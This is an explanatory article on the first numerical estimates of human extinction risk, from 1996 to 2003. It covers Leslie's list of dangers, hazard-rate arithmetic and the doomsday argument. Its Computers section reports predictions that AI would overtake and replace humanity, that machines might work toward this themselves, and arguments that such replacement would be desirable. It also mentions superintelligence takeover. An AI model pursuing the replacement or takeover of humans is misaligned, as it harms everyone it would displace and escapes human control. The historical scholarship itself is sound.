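# The first numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction, 1996 to 2003

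## What an estimate of human extinction has to specify

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Between 1996 and 2003, three writers estimated the probability of extinction or something close to it. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie put the risk that humans would die out within five centuries at 30 percent. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, thought any estimate below 25 percent was misguided. Sir Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (Bostrom, 2006), a short article for the World Economic Forum's annual publication, lists the three figures together, which makes them look like measurements of the same quantity.

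The three estimates measure different things. Leslie's 30 percent is the risk of extinction over 500 years. Bostrom's 25 percent covers a wider class of disaster and has no end date. Rees's 50 percent covers about a hundred years and concerns the fall of civilisation, which a great many people could survive. The figures therefore can't be meaningfully ranked by size.

### Event, horizon and bound

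An estimate must first specify the event, because the terms writers use for the end of the world overlap but differ in meaning. Collapse of civilisation is the loss of modern society's institutions and technology. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential disaster as an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes futures in which nobody dies early. One of Bostrom's examples is a world government that uses surveillance and mind control to stay in power for ever and bans the technology that might have improved human life.

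| Outcome | Collapse of civilisation | Human extinction | Existential disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern society falls and the survivors rebuild it | Yes | No | No |
| Modern society falls and nobody ever rebuilds it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A permanent world tyranny stops all progress | No | No | Yes |
| Every human dies and no other intelligent life follows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans die out and intelligent successors of their own making flourish | Unclear | Yes | Not necessarily |

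A collapse could also lead to extinction. Survivors might find the easily reached coal, oil and metal ores already gone, which would make recovery harder, and Bostrom thought it an open question whether a stone-age humanity would resist extinction better than any other animal species. A probability of collapse therefore helps in estimating the probability of extinction only when combined with an estimate of how often a collapse would end in extinction.

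An estimate must also specify its horizon, the period it covers. A 10 percent risk of extinction over ten years is more alarming than the same risk over ten thousand years.

An estimate also has to specify whether it is a best guess or a bound. Bostrom's 25 percent is a lower bound. Rees puts the odds that civilisation survives at "no better than fifty-fifty", which makes the risk of losing it at least 50 percent. Bostrom's 2006 article says Leslie's estimate of the risk exceeds 30 percent, which reads as a lower bound, whereas "30 percent" alone would read as a best guess. The distinction matters when the figures are combined, because averaging a lower bound with a best guess gives a number that nobody has proposed.

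### Changing the horizon

Two estimates of the same event over different periods can go on one scale if one assumes a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of the event per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. Write P(T) for the probability that the event happens within T years. The chance of getting through all T years is then 1 − P(T). If every year carries the same risk, the chance of getting through a single year is the T-th root of that number, and the chance of getting through t years is the yearly chance multiplied by itself t times. Subtracting from one gives the rule:

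P(t) = 1 − (1 − P(T))^(t/T)

In an invented example, the risk of extinction is 40 percent over 200 years, and the annual risk is constant. The chance of survival is then 0.6 over 200 years and the square root of 0.6, about 0.775, over 100 years. The risk over one century is therefore about 22.5 percent, which is a little more than half of 40 percent because the second century's risk applies only if humanity survives the first. The risk is about a quarter of one percent over a single year and about 92 percent over 1,000 years. Multiplying 40 percent by five to get the 1,000-year risk would give an impossible 200 percent.

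The rule is easy to apply, but it assumes that the hazard is constant over time, which is hard to defend. Bostrom held that, asteroids and comets aside, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, so by his account the hazard has already changed once within living memory. Dangers from a future technology begin when somebody builds it, and may shrink when somebody else builds a defence. In the invented example, all of the 40 percent might fall in the first century or all of it in the second, so the true figure for the first century could be anywhere from zero to 40 percent. The estimate of 22.5 percent comes from assuming a constant hazard.

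If the yearly risk of extinction stays constant, however small it is, the total risk approaches 100 percent as the period grows longer. Anyone who gives a figure well below 100 percent for all future time must therefore expect the yearly risk to fall fast enough that the risks for all years add up to a finite sum. Otherwise the figure applies to a limited period that its author has not stated.

### Subjective probability

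An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no past human extinctions to count, and nobody would be left to record one. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because of an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only situations containing observers can be observed. Even if life on most Earth-like planets died out before intelligence evolved, any creature able to look back over its own past would find itself on a planet where life had survived. Bostrom concluded that past survival is a poor reason to think humanity resilient.

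For a few dangers, researchers can estimate the risk from how often smaller versions of the event occur. Bostrom used an estimate that bodies a kilometre or more across strike the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Extinction would probably take a larger body, so the risk from impacts is small, and it is fairly well measured. Most of the dangers that worried Bostrom have no such record. For example, there have been no small-scale takeovers by a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, from which to estimate the rate of large ones.

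The remaining option is subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes something given their evidence. Bostrom said openly that his numbers were of this kind, and that by the probability of a risk he meant "the best current subjective estimate of the probability of the adverse outcome". His example is the first atomic explosion, which some people at the time feared might set fire to the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because those who had to decide could act only on what they knew.

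Two people can therefore give different probabilities without either having made a mistake, and a probability can change when someone learns something new. Some estimates are still wrong whatever the evidence, such as one that gives extinction a higher chance within the next century than within the next five.

The usual way to measure such a belief is a bet. If a ticket pays £100 when some event happens, a person willing to pay at most £30 for it thinks the event is about 30 percent likely. Bostrom mentioned a market version of this, the economist Robin Hanson's "idea futures", in which people trade claims about disputed questions and the price serves as the estimate. The method fails for extinction. "Only a fool would bet on human extinction," Bostrom wrote. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to pay out the winnings or collect them. Buyers should therefore offer nothing for the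 ticket, however likely they think extinction is, and its price would stay near zero.

Forecasters of extinction also can't be judged by their track records, as a weather forecaster can be by checking whether it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance. In his 2006 article Bostrom granted that attempts to quantify the risk involve "a large helping of subjective judgment". He also suspected that the sample was biased, because people who think the risk is large may be more likely to write books about it.

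### Odds on nuclear war before 1996

Well before Leslie, people quoted odds on catastrophe, usually nuclear war. Bostrom writes that President Kennedy "is said to have" put the chance of war between the United States and the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Bostrom took the figure from *13 Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Harvard Gazette (2007) printed the same odds for the same crisis but credited them to historians judging in hindsight, with an estimated toll of 100 million dead. A war with that toll would have been one of the worst events in history, and it would have killed about 3 percent of the people then alive.

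The crisis also shows how much such odds depend on what the person giving them knows. According to the Gazette, most of Kennedy's advisers had urged him to bomb the missile sites and then invade Cuba. The surviving Americans learned only at reunions after the Cold War that the Soviet force on the island had nine tactical nuclear missiles for use against an invasion, and that its commanders could fire them without asking Moscow. Anyone who had known this in October 1962 would have had reason to give a higher figure.

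Bostrom also cites a blunter remark than Kennedy's. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and shape early American nuclear strategy, "is reported to have said" that it was "absolutely certain" both that a nuclear war would come and that everyone would die in it. Bostrom's source is a 1979 essay by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, published some two decades after von Neumann's death, so the wording deserves little weight. Von Neumann's own writing on the subject is more measured. In *Can we survive technology*, his 1955 essay for Fortune, he argued that nuclear weapons had outpaced any plausible time scale for defence, and that even a minor invention might now decide a war before the other side could respond.

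The probability that nuclear war destroys humanity is the probability of the war multiplied by the probability that such a war would leave no survivors. Kennedy's odds cover only the first of these, while von Neumann, if he made the remark attributed to him, set both at one. If the chance of war were one half and the chance that war kills everyone were one in fifty (an invented figure), the risk of extinction would be 1 percent.

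The second factor was always the less certain guess. Kennedy's adviser Ted Sorensen, in Big Think's *Where does diplomacy fail, and when does force take over?*, described an escalation in which each side answers the other with bigger weapons until neither country is left and the fallout reaches the far corners of the earth. Bostrom was less certain. In 2002 he argued only that nobody could rule out extinction, because scientists did not understand the effects on climate well and future arsenals might exceed those of the Cold War. By 2006 he thought existing stockpiles were probably too small to kill everyone, even in an all-out war.

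Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, gave odds on extinction itself. The International Socialist Review (1958) reprinted an Associated Press report from February of that year in which he gave the human race an even chance of existing 40 years later. In a letter of August 1959, which the Russell Archives (2017) list as *BRACERS Record Detail for 131490*, he corrected a correspondent who thought he had predicted that humanity would "most likely" be extinguished by the end of the century. He replied that he had called the chances even. In Playboy's interview *Bertrand Russell* (1963), a few months after the Cuban crisis, he put the odds at "about three to one against survival" to the century's end, a 75 percent chance of extinction. If the risk is the same every year, his 1958 estimate implies about 1.7 percent a year and his 1963 estimate about 3.6 percent,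 roughly twice as much.

These probabilities of human extinction specify a time horizon and are decades older than Leslie's. The reasoning behind them covers only nuclear war. Russell thought that each confrontation brought a new risk of war. In *The Last Essay*, on McMaster University's site, he wrote of Cuba that Khrushchev had "allowed the world to live till the next crisis", and asked whether anyone could count on that always happening. This is an argument that war would come sooner or later, but he offered much less support for the claim that war would cause extinction. When Playboy asked him about the toll of a nuclear war, he called himself uninformed and gave a minimum of half the people of America and Russia and everyone in Western Europe and Britain, which would leave most of humanity alive.

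The historical record is better evidence about the risk of nuclear war than about the risk of extinction. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concedes that nobody can tell a yearly risk of nuclear war of 1 percent from one of 2 percent, but argues that we can still put limits on the risk. A risk of 1 percent a day, for instance, would make war almost certain within a year (about 97 percent, by the rule above), which is absurd given the decades without one. The argument works to the extent that a war would leave survivors to notice it. Decades without extinction are weaker evidence of a low risk, since nobody would be left to observe an extinction.

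An estimate of extinction from all causes has to cover engineered disease, asteroids and machines as well as bombs, and allow for dangers that nobody has thought of. A figure for one cause gives only a lower bound. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) gave a date, 13 November 2026, rather than a probability. In the 1960s, astronomers estimating how many civilisations in the galaxy might be sending signals found that the answer depended mainly on the average lifetime of such a civilisation, which was uncertain by several orders of magnitude. An average lifetime does imply a hazard rate from all causes, but for civilisations anywhere, and a civilisation can stop transmitting without dying out. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a probability of human extinction from any cause three years before Leslie did. His *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*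 (1993) concluded with 95 percent confidence that the species would last between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, which leaves a 2.5 percent chance of extinction within the first 5,100. Gott worked from the age of the species, about 200,000 years, and the assumption that the present is no special moment in its history. His calculation uses no information about particular dangers, whereas Leslie's 30 percent starts from a list of them.

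## Leslie's list of dangers and his starting figure of 5 percent, 1996

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Ontario, came to the subject of human extinction through cosmology. He had written for years on why the physical constants of the universe seem to suit intelligent life. One possible answer is an observation selection effect. If there are many universes, observers can find themselves only in one that permits observers. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's short biography, *John Leslie, M.Litt. (Oxford), F.R.S.C*, he applied the same reasoning to time and asked when in history a human should expect to live. In March 1996 Routledge published Leslie's *The End of the World* and advertised it as the first comprehensive survey of potential catastrophes.

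Leslie first judged, from the dangers themselves, that humans had about a 5 percent chance of dying out within five centuries. He then raised the figure to 30 percent because of the doomsday argument, which treats our early place among all humans who will ever live as evidence that there will not be very many more. The 5 percent is therefore a prior, the probability he held before considering that evidence. The doomsday argument needs a prior because, as the philosopher Mark Greenberg explained in *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, in the London Review of Books, it only gives people a reason to raise whatever estimate they have already made from ordinary evidence.

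Leslie's 5 percent figure is much less well known than his 30 percent. The philosopher Quentin Smith's journal review, *John Leslie, The End Of The World* (1998), gives 30 percent as the book's estimate and adds in a note that Leslie had explained the 5 percent to Smith privately. Bostrom (2009) quotes only the 30 percent and remarks that it rests partly on the doomsday argument.

### A guesstimate and a list

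Leslie (1996) explained the 5 percent in *The end is nigh*, a newspaper article published in Times Higher Education on 16 February, a few weeks before the book came out. He called the figure a "guesstimate" but denied that he had simply made it up. He supported it with a list of dangers but did no calculations with them. If the risk is the same every year, 5 percent over five centuries comes to about 1 percent per century. Bertrand Russell's odds of 1958 implied that nuclear war alone carried a higher risk than that every year.

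The book's list is longer than the article's. Ronald Bracewell, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, set out the book's list in his 1996 review for Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later*.

| Group | Dangers |
|---|---|
| Well recognised | Nuclear, biological and chemical war; loss of the ozone layer; greenhouse warming; pollution; disease |
| Natural, often overlooked | Volcanoes; asteroids and comets; an ice age caused by an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other great explosions in space; the unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
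| Man-made, often overlooked | People ceasing to raise children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; failure of some other technology that had become vital; a new big bang made in a laboratory; a phase transition that destroys everything; extraterrestrials; something unknown |
| From philosophy | Threats associated with religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

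Leslie's entries under philosophy include negative utilitarianism and the prisoner's dilemma. Negative utilitarianism is the view that morality consists in reducing suffering, which implies that an empty planet would be ideal because it would contain no suffering. A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself, but all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated, as in an arms race.

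The lawyer John Reilly, in a review republished on the site *The Long View*, called the book "a bit of a mess" and complained that Leslie had piled up his scenarios with little regard for order or plausibility (Reilly 1998). The complaint matters for the 5 percent figure because a long list of possible disasters supports a high estimate only if some of them are likely and would leave no survivors.

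### Why nobody would survive

A disaster that killed 99 percent of the world's population in 1996, when it was 5.7 billion, would have left 57 million people alive. Showing that a danger on the list could cause extinction therefore requires an argument that the last survivors would die too. Leslie gives one in his article for some dangers but not for others.

On nuclear war, Leslie argued mainly that it might happen. The Soviet Union had collapsed but its bombs still existed, the danger of an accidental war might be higher than ever, and poor countries were acquiring nuclear weapons. Quill and Quire's May 1996 review, *The End of the World*, praised the book's up-to-date detail on false alarms in military detection systems. The arguments that such a war would leave no survivors came from other people. The New York Review of Books recounts two of them, both involving effects that would reach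 countries no bomb had hit. In 1982 the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that a nuclear war might destroy the ozone layer and make the Earth uninhabitable for humans. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues proposed the "nuclear winter" hypothesis, in which smoke from burning cities darkens the upper atmosphere for years, crops fail everywhere and the survivors of the war starve.

Leslie discusses the danger of biological war more fully. Genetic engineers could make what were in effect new diseases, and an attacker could spread them through the air as an aerosol. An attacker would normally hold back from using a weapon that might kill its own people, but it could vaccinate them first, which makes an attack more likely. If the vaccine then failed, the attacker's population would die along with everyone else's. This explains how a government might release a weapon it would otherwise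 be too frightened to use, but not how the disease would reach isolated communities that neither side had attacked.

The same difficulty arises with natural disease. Leslie pointed out that diseases develop new strains quickly in crowded cities and that travellers spread them round the world. He gave the example of myxomatosis, a virus that killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits when it first reached Australia. He also asked how lucky humans were that AIDS does not spread by coughing, as a related virus does in sheep. But the rabbits also show how hard it is for a disease to wipe out a species. If a virus as deadly as myxomatosis infected every human being, about 11 million people out of 5.7 billion would survive. Their civilisation would be gone, and they might be scattered and short of food, so extinction could still follow, but it would need a second cause besides the virus.

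Leslie had a better argument about the ozone layer, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light. People can protect their own skin, but nobody can "cover the world's plants and animals with sunburn cream". He worried most about phytoplankton, the microscopic drifting organisms on which life in the ocean depends. In this scenario, humans would die out because their food supply failed, and no country is remote enough to escape that. He added that efforts to limit the gases responsible were running into difficulties.

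Leslie thought greenhouse warming could kill everyone if it became self-reinforcing. As land and seabed warmed, they could release huge amounts of methane, which warms the planet about 30 times as strongly as carbon dioxide, molecule for molecule. The methane would cause more warming, which would release more methane. He thought the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had rejected the worst-case estimates to reach a consensus that would sway politicians.

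A loop of this kind makes warming worse but does not necessarily make it run away. If each degree of warming releases enough methane to cause another half a degree, the first degree leads to a half, the half to a quarter, and so on, for a total of two degrees. The warming grows without limit only if each degree causes at least one more. Leslie described the loop, but he relied on "numerous climatologists", whom he did not name in the article, for the claim that it was strong enough to run away.

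Leslie also thought that warming, ozone loss, thousands of synthetic chemicals, the destruction of forests and reefs, and farming's dependence on a few species might together cause an environmental collapse, and that a growing population would make it worse. He gave the population's doubling time as 35 years, which corresponds to growth of about 2 percent a year. Bracewell put growth in mid-1996 at 1.4 percent, which gives a doubling time of about 50 years. Bracewell also raised the objection that pollution would spare the large and thinly populated parts of the world. He reported Leslie's reply that some effects of pollution are global and might kill everyone.

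One danger in the book is a low birth rate, which could end humanity without any disaster. According to Reilly, Leslie said that humanity would be extinct by 2400 if the whole world had Germany's birth rate. A rough calculation gives a slower decline. German women in the mid-1990s had about 1.3 children each, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, so each generation would be about 0.62 times the size of the one before. After fourteen generations, or roughly four centuries, the population would fall from 5.7 billion to about 7 million. If the decline never stopped, it would end in extinction, but probably not within Leslie's five centuries.

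### Physics experiments and self-copying organisms

Leslie did not have to argue separately that some of his dangers would leave no survivors, because they would destroy the planet or everything living on it. Two of these came from high-energy physics. In the first, a particle accelerator makes a small lump of quark matter, a hypothetical dense form of matter. The lump converts whatever it touches into more quark matter until it has consumed the Earth. In the second, an accelerator disturbs the vacuum. Leslie compared the field that fills space to a ball resting in a hollow. A violent enough shove might push the ball over the edge into a deeper valley, and a bubble of the new state would then spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy the galaxy.

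Physicists usually answered such fears by pointing to cosmic rays, particles that arrive from space at enormous speed. These have been striking matter for billions of years without causing either disaster, so a weaker collision in a laboratory should be harmless. Leslie thought this answer incomplete in both cases. Any quark matter made by cosmic rays would appear as tiny lumps in the thin upper atmosphere, where it might decay before it touched enough ordinary matter to grow. A lump made inside an accelerator might have more matter within reach. He accepted that cosmic rays had already produced collisions up to a certain energy without disrupting the vacuum. But some physicists expected accelerators to pass the energy needed for that disaster within two centuries, and cosmic rays provide no evidence about the safety of collisions more violent than their own.

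Leslie conceded that most people expected quark matter to repel ordinary matter, which would make the first disaster impossible, though "nobody can yet be sure". Reilly dismissed the vacuum disaster as fanciful, but noted that it alarmed some people enough to picket Fermilab, the accelerator laboratory near Chicago. Leslie showed only that nobody had ruled these disasters out, which justifies a probability above zero but gives almost no guidance on how high it should be.

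Genetic engineering and nanotechnology threaten everyone in a different way, by producing things that multiply. In a "green scum disaster", an organism modified for use in farming reproduces well enough to choke out everything else. In a "grey goo calamity", machines that copy themselves do the same. Leslie described nanotechnology as the use of very tiny machines that carry their own miniature computers and so can make all sorts of things, including copies of themselves. If nothing stopped it, a machine whose numbers doubled every hour would become more than a billion machines in 30 hours.

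Bacteria can multiply faster than that, but they have not covered the Earth, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. Green scum and grey goo would have to escape such limits, and Leslie offered no evidence that anyone could build something that did. He thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries away, which is within his five-century horizon, so it could still contribute to the 5 percent.

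### Computers

Leslie then turned from the miniature computers inside grey goo to full-sized ones, which he wrote "are what pose the main threat in the near future". This follows his remark that grey goo would take centuries, so he may have meant only that computers were the nearer of those two dangers. Taken by itself, the sentence would mean that computers were also a greater near-term threat than nuclear war or disease. He gave three reasons for concern about computers, only one of which involves artificial intelligence.

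The first was that computers control nuclear weapons, though governments keep the extent of that control secret. A faulty computer could start a war by reporting an attack that had not happened. This is a cause of nuclear war rather than a new way for humanity to die out, so survival would depend on the effects on climate and ozone, as in any other nuclear war.

His second reason was that societies increasingly depended on information systems that "might break down catastrophically". Later, answering a criticism from Smith, Leslie gave an example by quoting a magazine report of September 1996 on the year-2000 problem, a flaw that left many older computers unable to tell the year 2000 from 1900. The most extreme forecasts in the report were that 45,000 mainframe computers would crash and paralyse whole societies. The report also cited a warning from the US Defense Department that some weapon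 systems could run out of control. The year 2000 began without any such breakdown, after governments and companies had spent heavily on repairs. Even if whole societies had been paralysed, the failures could have caused extinction only by setting off the weapons, which was the first danger.

The third reason was that machines might replace humans altogether. Leslie wrote that people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century, and that several of them suggested it might be good if computers then replaced everyone. The computers could be happier and longer-lived than humans, as well as cleverer. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this, and Leslie added that the computers "might soon be working towards it themselves".

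He named none of these people in the article, but researchers who held such views at the time are easy to find. One was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Platt (1995) reported in *Superhumanism* that Moravec predicted robots would match human intelligence by 2040 and then displace humans as the dominant form of life on Earth. Moravec considered this both desirable and inevitable. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, with the computing power of a supercomputer of the day, which he thought comparable to that of a reptile.

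Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, expected a more gradual change. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) argued that people would first replace worn-out parts of their bodies and would eventually "entirely replace our brains" using nanotechnology. Nobody would have to die in this process, so whether humans would have become extinct by the end depends on whether a person with an artificial brain is still human. This question doesn't arise in Moravec's forecast, because the robots he described are separate beings that take over from humans.

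Replacement by machines also differs from the other dangers on Leslie's list because intelligent beings would still exist afterwards. A war that killed everyone would be a loss on almost any view, but someone who cares only about how much intelligence or happiness the world contains might prefer the machines. Leslie answered that it is "far from clear" that computers would ever be truly conscious, however clever they became. He assumed that only a conscious being can have a life worth living. If the machines were not conscious, replacing humans with them would end every life worth living. The machines also would not be happier than humans, since something that feels nothing cannot be happy.

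This argument requires only doubt about machine consciousness. Someone who thought computers would quite likely be conscious would still have reason to object to a replacement that nobody could reverse. The doubt does not change the probability of replacement, because a machine could outcompete people or kill them without feeling anything. Prospect's *Lock up your laptops* describes a common belief that computers cannot replace humans because they cannot be conscious, and rightly calls this a non sequitur. Leslie avoided the mistake and used the doubt only to judge how bad replacement would be.

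The philosopher Eric Dietrich later argued, in *After The Humans Are Gone*, that the best thing for humans and for the rest of life on Earth would be to build intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction. Leslie had counted opinions like this as dangers in themselves. He complained of philosophers who held that the end of all intelligent life would be no tragedy because people who will never exist cannot have a right to be born. He wrote that such doctrines would threaten human survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers".

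Leslie did not estimate the risk from artificial intelligence separately. But he counted the replacement of humans by machines as human extinction, so his figure before applying the doomsday argument implies a risk of replacement of at most 5 percent over five centuries. The summary of his later paper, *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999), still mentioned computers as possible replacements for humans, but left out their control of weapons and the failure of information systems.

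### Bracewell's objection

In the book, Leslie wrote that he felt "inclined to say" that humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries was perhaps as high as 70 percent. He did not combine the probabilities of the separate risks he had listed, on the ground that the total risk "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent". Bracewell criticised him for this, arguing that actuaries routinely combine such risks. A person faces many causes of death, each with its own probability at each age, and an actuary can still calculate the overall chance of dying in any year and the average length of life.

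Bracewell was right about the mathematics. Leslie's reason is a good one for not simply adding the risks together, since risks of 40, 50 and 30 percent would come to 120 percent. The correct method is to multiply the chances of survival. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that three independent dangers would each cause extinction within the period, the combined risk is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

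The chance of surviving all three risks just given is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.21. The combined risk is therefore 79 percent, and it cannot exceed 100 percent for any set of risks.

An actuary would work year by year, which also allows for dangers that begin at different times. The next example uses three invented dangers. War and disease each carry a constant yearly risk. Machines pose no risk for the first hundred years and a constant yearly risk after that.

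| Invented danger | Yearly risk | Risk over 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| War | 1 in 5,000 | 9.5 percent |
| Disease | 1 in 10,000 | 4.9 percent |
| Machines | None for 100 years, then 1 in 2,500 | 14.8 percent |
| All three, if independent | 3 in 10,000, rising to about 7 in 10,000 | 26.7 percent |

The combined risk of 26.7 percent is lower than the three risks' sum of 29.2 percent because humanity can die out only once. The average survival time is about 1,500 years. For risks as small as those behind Leslie's 5 percent, the combined risk is almost the same as the sum. For example, risks of 1, 2 and 2 percent add up to 5 percent and combine to 4.9 percent.

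To do the same for real dangers, Leslie would have needed a probability for each of them and an account of how it changes over the centuries. He had rough dates for a few, such as two or three centuries for grey goo, but no yearly rates for the technological dangers. He would have had to guess each rate, and these guesses would have been no firmer than his guess at the total, but they would have been easier to criticise. A reader who thought the vacuum disaster impossible could have removed it and seen how much of the 5 percent remained, and Leslie would have had to say how much he attributed to computers.

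He would also have needed to know how the dangers depend on one another. The formula assumes they are independent, but several on his list are plainly connected. A computer fault that starts a nuclear war belongs under both computers and war, and counting it twice makes the total too high. In the invented example, even if each risk were known exactly, the total could vary by a factor of about two, from 14.8 percent if the dangers overlapped as much as possible to 29.2 percent if no two of them could happen together.

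Two entries in the book's list cover unknown dangers, one natural and one man-made. Life insurers can allow for causes of death that nobody has thought of, because their tables count all deaths, whatever the cause. Leslie had no such table, so any probability for these two entries had to be a guess.

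## How the doomsday argument raised Leslie's figure to 30 percent

Leslie raised his estimate from 5 percent to 30 percent because of one more piece of evidence, the point in human history at which he was living. The cosmologist Brandon Carter had the idea first, in the early 1980s, but kept fairly quiet about it. Leslie heard rumours of it from the physicist Frank Tipler, and in 1989 he was the first to explain it clearly in print. According to *The Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom, 2002), a chapter of the book *Anthropic Bias*, several other people, including Gott, seem to have found the argument independently.

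### Two urns and a birth rank

Bostrom illustrates the reasoning with two urns that look the same. One contains ten balls, numbered from 1 to 10, and the other contains a million, numbered from 1 up. You choose an urn by tossing a coin, draw one ball at random and see the number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in a million from the large one. Since you were equally likely to choose either urn, you should now be 99.999 percent sure that you chose the small one.

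In the doomsday argument, the balls stand for all the humans who will ever live, numbered in order of birth, so the number on your ball is your birth rank. Someone alive at the end of the twentieth century has a rank of about 60 billion. The total number of humans might be 200 billion if humanity dies out soon, or 200 trillion if it survives and spreads. A rank of 60 billion is possible in both cases but more likely if the total is small.

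Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, answered the objection that every particular rank is improbable, so nobody should be surprised by theirs. He replied that improbability alone proves nothing, but that the rank is evidence because it is a thousand times less probable on one hypothesis than on the other.

In his newspaper article, Leslie used proportions instead of ranks. The population had grown so fast that roughly one in ten of all humans born so far was still alive. If the species ended soon, a reader in 1996 would have had a fairly ordinary place in its history. If it lasted for a very long time, perhaps only one in 10,000 of all humans would have been alive at the same time as that reader, and if it colonised the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one in ten million. Leslie thought people should be reluctant to believe they were so exceptional when they could easily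 believe that nuclear war or some other disaster would soon end the species.

### From 5 percent to 98 percent

Bayes' rule turns this reluctance into a number. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 5 percent is odds of 5 to 95:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. Here the evidence is that you are alive now, and the hypotheses are long survival and what Leslie called Doom Soon, the early extinction of the human race. With his fractions the factor is:

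(1/10) ÷ (1/10,000) = 1,000

Multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 1,000 gives 5,000 to 95, or about a 98 percent probability of Doom Soon. Bostrom reaches the same result from totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion people. The number of people alive now cancels out, so only the ratio between the two totals matters. With the galactic fraction of one in ten million, the factor would be a million and the probability would exceed 99.99 percent.

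The result still depends heavily on the initial estimate of 5 percent. Someone who started with an estimate of one in a million for Doom Soon would raise it to about one in a thousand after applying the factor of 1,000.

The factor of 1,000 also depends on comparing extinction now with survival for hundreds of thousands of years. Leslie's figure covers the next five centuries, and surviving those would not guarantee such a long future. The following table assumes 60 billion births so far, 6 billion people alive, and 80 million births a year from now on, which would keep the population steady if people lived for 75 years. The last column gives the Bayes factor for extinction after 250 years, the middle of Leslie's period, against extinction at the later date.

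| Extinction after | Humans ever born | Share alive now | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 years | 80 billion | 1 in 13 | 1 |
| 1,000 years | 140 billion | 1 in 23 | 1.75 |
| 10,000 years | 860 billion | 1 in 143 | 11 |
| 100,000 years | 8 trillion | 1 in 1,340 | 101 |
| 750,000 years | 60 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 751 |

The evidence barely distinguishes extinction in 250 years from extinction in 1,000, because few extra people would be born in between, and this limits how far the argument can raise the risk for the next five centuries. Suppose someone gives a 5 percent chance to extinction after 250 years, 9.5 percent to extinction after 1,000 years and the remaining 85.5 percent to survival for 750,000 years. Applying the argument in full raises the first figure to about 47 percent, not 98, and the second to about 52 percent, while the chance of long survival falls to about 1 percent.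 The argument therefore mainly lowers the probability of a very long future, and is much less useful for estimating the century in which extinction would happen.

### Why Leslie stopped at 30 or 40 percent

Leslie gave two different figures within a few weeks. In his article of February 1996, he wrote that he had begun by putting the risk of extinction at about 5 percent and had found himself "changing this to 40 per cent". His book then put the chance of survival at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", as quoted by Bracewell in Times Higher Education. That wording makes 70 percent his most hopeful figure, so it is compatible with a 40 percent risk. Because a book is usually finished well before it is published, the later date of Leslie's book doesn't establish that he had become less worried.

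Working backwards from his figures gives the Bayes factors they imply. This is a reconstruction:

| Leslie's figures | Odds before | Odds after | Implied Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent raised to 30 percent | 5 to 95 | 30 to 70 | 8.1 |
| 5 percent raised to 40 percent | 5 to 95 | 40 to 60 | 12.7 |

Both factors are far below the 1,000 that Leslie's fractions give. In the table of extinction dates, they correspond to humanity otherwise lasting roughly 7,000 to 12,000 years, but Leslie was thinking of survivors who might fill the galaxy.

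Leslie told Smith that he went no higher than 30 percent because the universe "may well be indeterminist to a significant extent". In an indeterministic universe, the present does not fully determine the future. Leslie (1997), in *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, accepted that indeterminism weakens Carter's argument, because there may be no guaranteed fact about how many humans will ever have existed.

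Leslie's argument may be weaker if the number of people who will ever live is not yet fixed. Suppose a clerk is handing out numbered tickets in order and has just given you number 7. After ticket 10 he will toss a fair coin, then stop if it lands heads or go on to a million if it lands tails. You would have received ticket 7 either way, and the coin still has an even chance of landing heads, so it would be odd to tell the clerk that your low number makes heads almost certain. If he had tossed the coin in advance and sealed the result in an envelope, the number of tickets would already be fixed, like the number of balls in an urn, and Leslie's reasoning would be stronger.

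Humanity's future probably depends on both settled facts and undetermined events. Quark matter either attracts ordinary matter or does not, though nobody knows which, whereas a decision to start a war in 2300 may depend on events that are not yet determined. Leslie thought the doomsday argument kept some force even in an indeterministic world, as a warning against believing that a long future "is as good as determined".

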